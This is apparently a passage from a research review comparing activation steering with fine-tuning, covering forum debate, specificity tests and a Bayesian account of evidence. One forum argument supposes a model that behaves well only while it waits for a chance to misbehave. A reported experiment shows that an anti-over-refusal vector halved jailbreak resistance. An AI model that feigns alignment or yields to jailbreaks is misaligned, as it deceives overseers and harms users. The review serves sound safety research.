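Optimised steering beats both the others on only two criteria, usability and specificity. Specificity matters more here because it concerns whether an edit changes only what it is meant to change. The evidence given for it is that ReFT lets researchers choose which layers and tokens to edit. This shows where the edit is made, but we would need to measure the model's other behaviour to know whether the edit affects anything else.

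Ostermann and colleagues call the ratings "indicative rather than definitive". They also warn that changing a model's behaviour is not the same as explaining it. Their proposal to treat steering as adaptation is therefore compatible with using it to study a model, provided that the evidence for an explanation comes from something other than the change in behaviour.

### Steering or training for the behaviour directly

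If steering is a way to adapt models, it has to compete with ordinary training. People have debated this at length in online AI safety forums, where one sceptic asked why anyone would adjust activations by hand instead of improving the data or the reward and training for the desired behaviour. The objection draws on the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that general methods using a lot of computation tend to beat methods built on human insight.

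In answer, the same contributor suggested that a model may sometimes have a representation of exactly the change we want, even though we don't know how to express it in a prompt or in training examples. Someone replied that this is a better argument for steering with sparse-autoencoder features than with vectors made from contrasting prompts. The contributor partly agreed, but thought that subtracting activations might still get closer to a natural feature than training on the same prompts, because subtraction has less freedom to find something else. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence for this.

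Other defenders of steering argued that training stops having an effect once a model gives the right answers. If a model behaves well only because it is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave, more training on good behaviour might just reinforce that strategy, whereas a steering vector could alter the internal state behind it. Another contributor compared this to a person who always walks to the donut shop when hungry. Rewarding that choice teaches the person nothing new, but the smell of donuts can still strengthen their desire for one.

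A critic asked for a more definite claim. To improve on well-run training from human feedback, steering would need to learn from fewer examples or generalise better from easy cases to ones that people cannot judge accurately. The analogies do not show that it does either.

There is some evidence on the first point. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) used steering and LoRA, with small sets of examples, to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more truthful. Steering worked better at every size tested, and LoRA damaged the model's general abilities more as the number of examples grew. The paper covers one model and one task, and does not present the comparison as exhaustive. In *AxBench*, by contrast, with only 144 examples per concept, LoReFT steered much better than a difference-of-means vector.

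A method that can adjust only one direction is less able to overfit, whatever that direction represents. So even a consistent advantage with few training examples would not show that a steering vector matches something in the model.

One respondent in the forum discussion *What's the theory of impact for activation vectors?* doubts that research on learning from fewer examples will do much to reduce the risk from misaligned AI, but is more hopeful about unexplored uses of steering for interpretability. In *Intentional design*, the interpretability company Goodfire proposes that researchers find out what a model is learning during training and use that knowledge to guide the training. Goodfire argues that this respects the Bitter Lesson, since nobody writes human rules into the network. If the approach works, researchers will use the same tools to study models and to change them.

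### What side effects reveal

A vector's side effects matter whichever purpose it serves. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities. Control specificity means closely related behaviour stays the same, and robust specificity means it stays the same even under unusual or hostile conditions. They report that the original ReFT paper tested none of the three, which is another reason to question the plus in the table above.

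They steered four models for two purposes. One was to stop the models from refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The other was to make them trust a supplied text when it contradicts what they learned in training. These are the results for difference-of-means vectors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Purpose of the vector | Test | Before | After |
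|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer needless refusals | Answers harmless questions | 84% | 92% |
| | Responds safely to harmful requests | 97% | 93% |
| | Responds safely when a jailbreak precedes the request | 55% | 27% |
| More trust in the supplied text | Follows a text that contradicts its memory | 35% | 52% |
| | Answers correctly with no text | 49% | 48% |
| | Answers correctly with an irrelevant text | 46% | 25% |

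A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. The third test suggests that we have misnamed both vectors, although each looked precise on the first two. A vector for trusting relevant information should not make an irrelevant text more harmful, such as one that gives the 1996 winner of a basketball championship when the question is about 1994. "Rely on whatever text is there" seems a better description, although the test counts only correct answers, so some of the decline may come from other mistakes.

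Goyal and Daumé suggest an explanation for the jailbreaks. In a two-dimensional summary of the activations, harmful requests with a jailbreak lie close to harmless questions. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless questions would then also make it more willing to answer these harmful requests. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by intervening on the model.

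A vector's side effects do not depend only on whether it was trained with gradient descent. In Qwen2.5-7B, a vector trained to reduce refusals lowered a general-knowledge score from 62% to 33%, while a difference-of-means vector lowered it by only 3 points. But when Goyal and Daumé left examples of refusing harmful requests out of the training data, the trained vector also lowered the score by only 3 points. The untrained vectors also reduced resistance to jailbreaks.

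The angle between two steering vectors only partly predicts their side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models, and found that similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the effects. Often, steering behaviour A increased B, while steering B reduced A. Cosine similarity cannot account for this difference, because A's similarity to B is the same as B's to A.

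A vector with few side effects could still work through a route the model does not normally use. Specificity tests can show that a description of a vector is wrong, but passing them does not show that the vector is part of the model's own mechanism.

### Fine-tuning by origin, evidence by later testing

Sinii and colleagues trained vectors for mathematical reasoning by rewarding correct answers, without a hypothesis about the model. This was fine-tuning in every ordinary sense, and the researchers investigated how the vectors worked only afterwards. People can also fine-tune models for research from the start. Minder and colleagues mention models that people train to have known, unusual properties so that others can study them.

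I think this view is right. We can use a method's origin to decide which mistakes to look for, but its result can still become evidence. People took aspirin for decades before experiments with it helped to explain inflammation. But almost any analysis of a trained vector could then be mistaken for a discovery about the model, so we need to say what a later test must add.

Success in training adds little because we would expect it whether or not the model already used the proposed mechanism. We can express this in terms of odds:

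odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if it is false)

Suppose we give a claim about a mechanism a 50% chance of being true. If training would succeed 99% of the time when the claim is true and 95% of the time when it is false, success raises our estimate only to 51%. If the claim would pass another test 80% of the time when it is true but 10% of the time when it is false, passing raises our estimate to 89%. These numbers are invented, and in practice we can only guess at them, but they illustrate why a test is useful only if the claim could fail it and a rival explanation predicts a different result.

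Testing on new examples of the training task is often not enough. It can rule out memorisation, but the misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 also worked on new names. Repeating the training where no mechanism could exist, as control tasks do, helps. A claim that a model normally uses a direction also needs some evidence from runs in which nobody adds the vector.

Sinii and colleagues met several of these demands when they read their last-layer vector in Qwen2.5-Math-7B as "To" and then got most of the vector's gain from that word alone. Training had not rewarded this result, and the test could easily have failed. The result supports a claim about how the vector works and how sensitive the model is to the first word of its output, but not the claim that the vector switches on a general reasoning mechanism.

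To check whether very different vectors would do equally well, they also trained new vectors at two middle layers that had to be perpendicular to the originals. Neither matched the original's performance. This is some evidence that those directions matter, although Cai and colleagues found eight perpendicular sets of vectors that all worked in another model.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same interpretation of the last-layer vector was less clear. The vector's cosine similarity to its closest word was only 0.12, compared with 0.37 for "To" in Qwen. The vector most strongly promoted "Step" at the start of an answer. When the model always chose the most probable next token, appending "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector also disturbs every later word.
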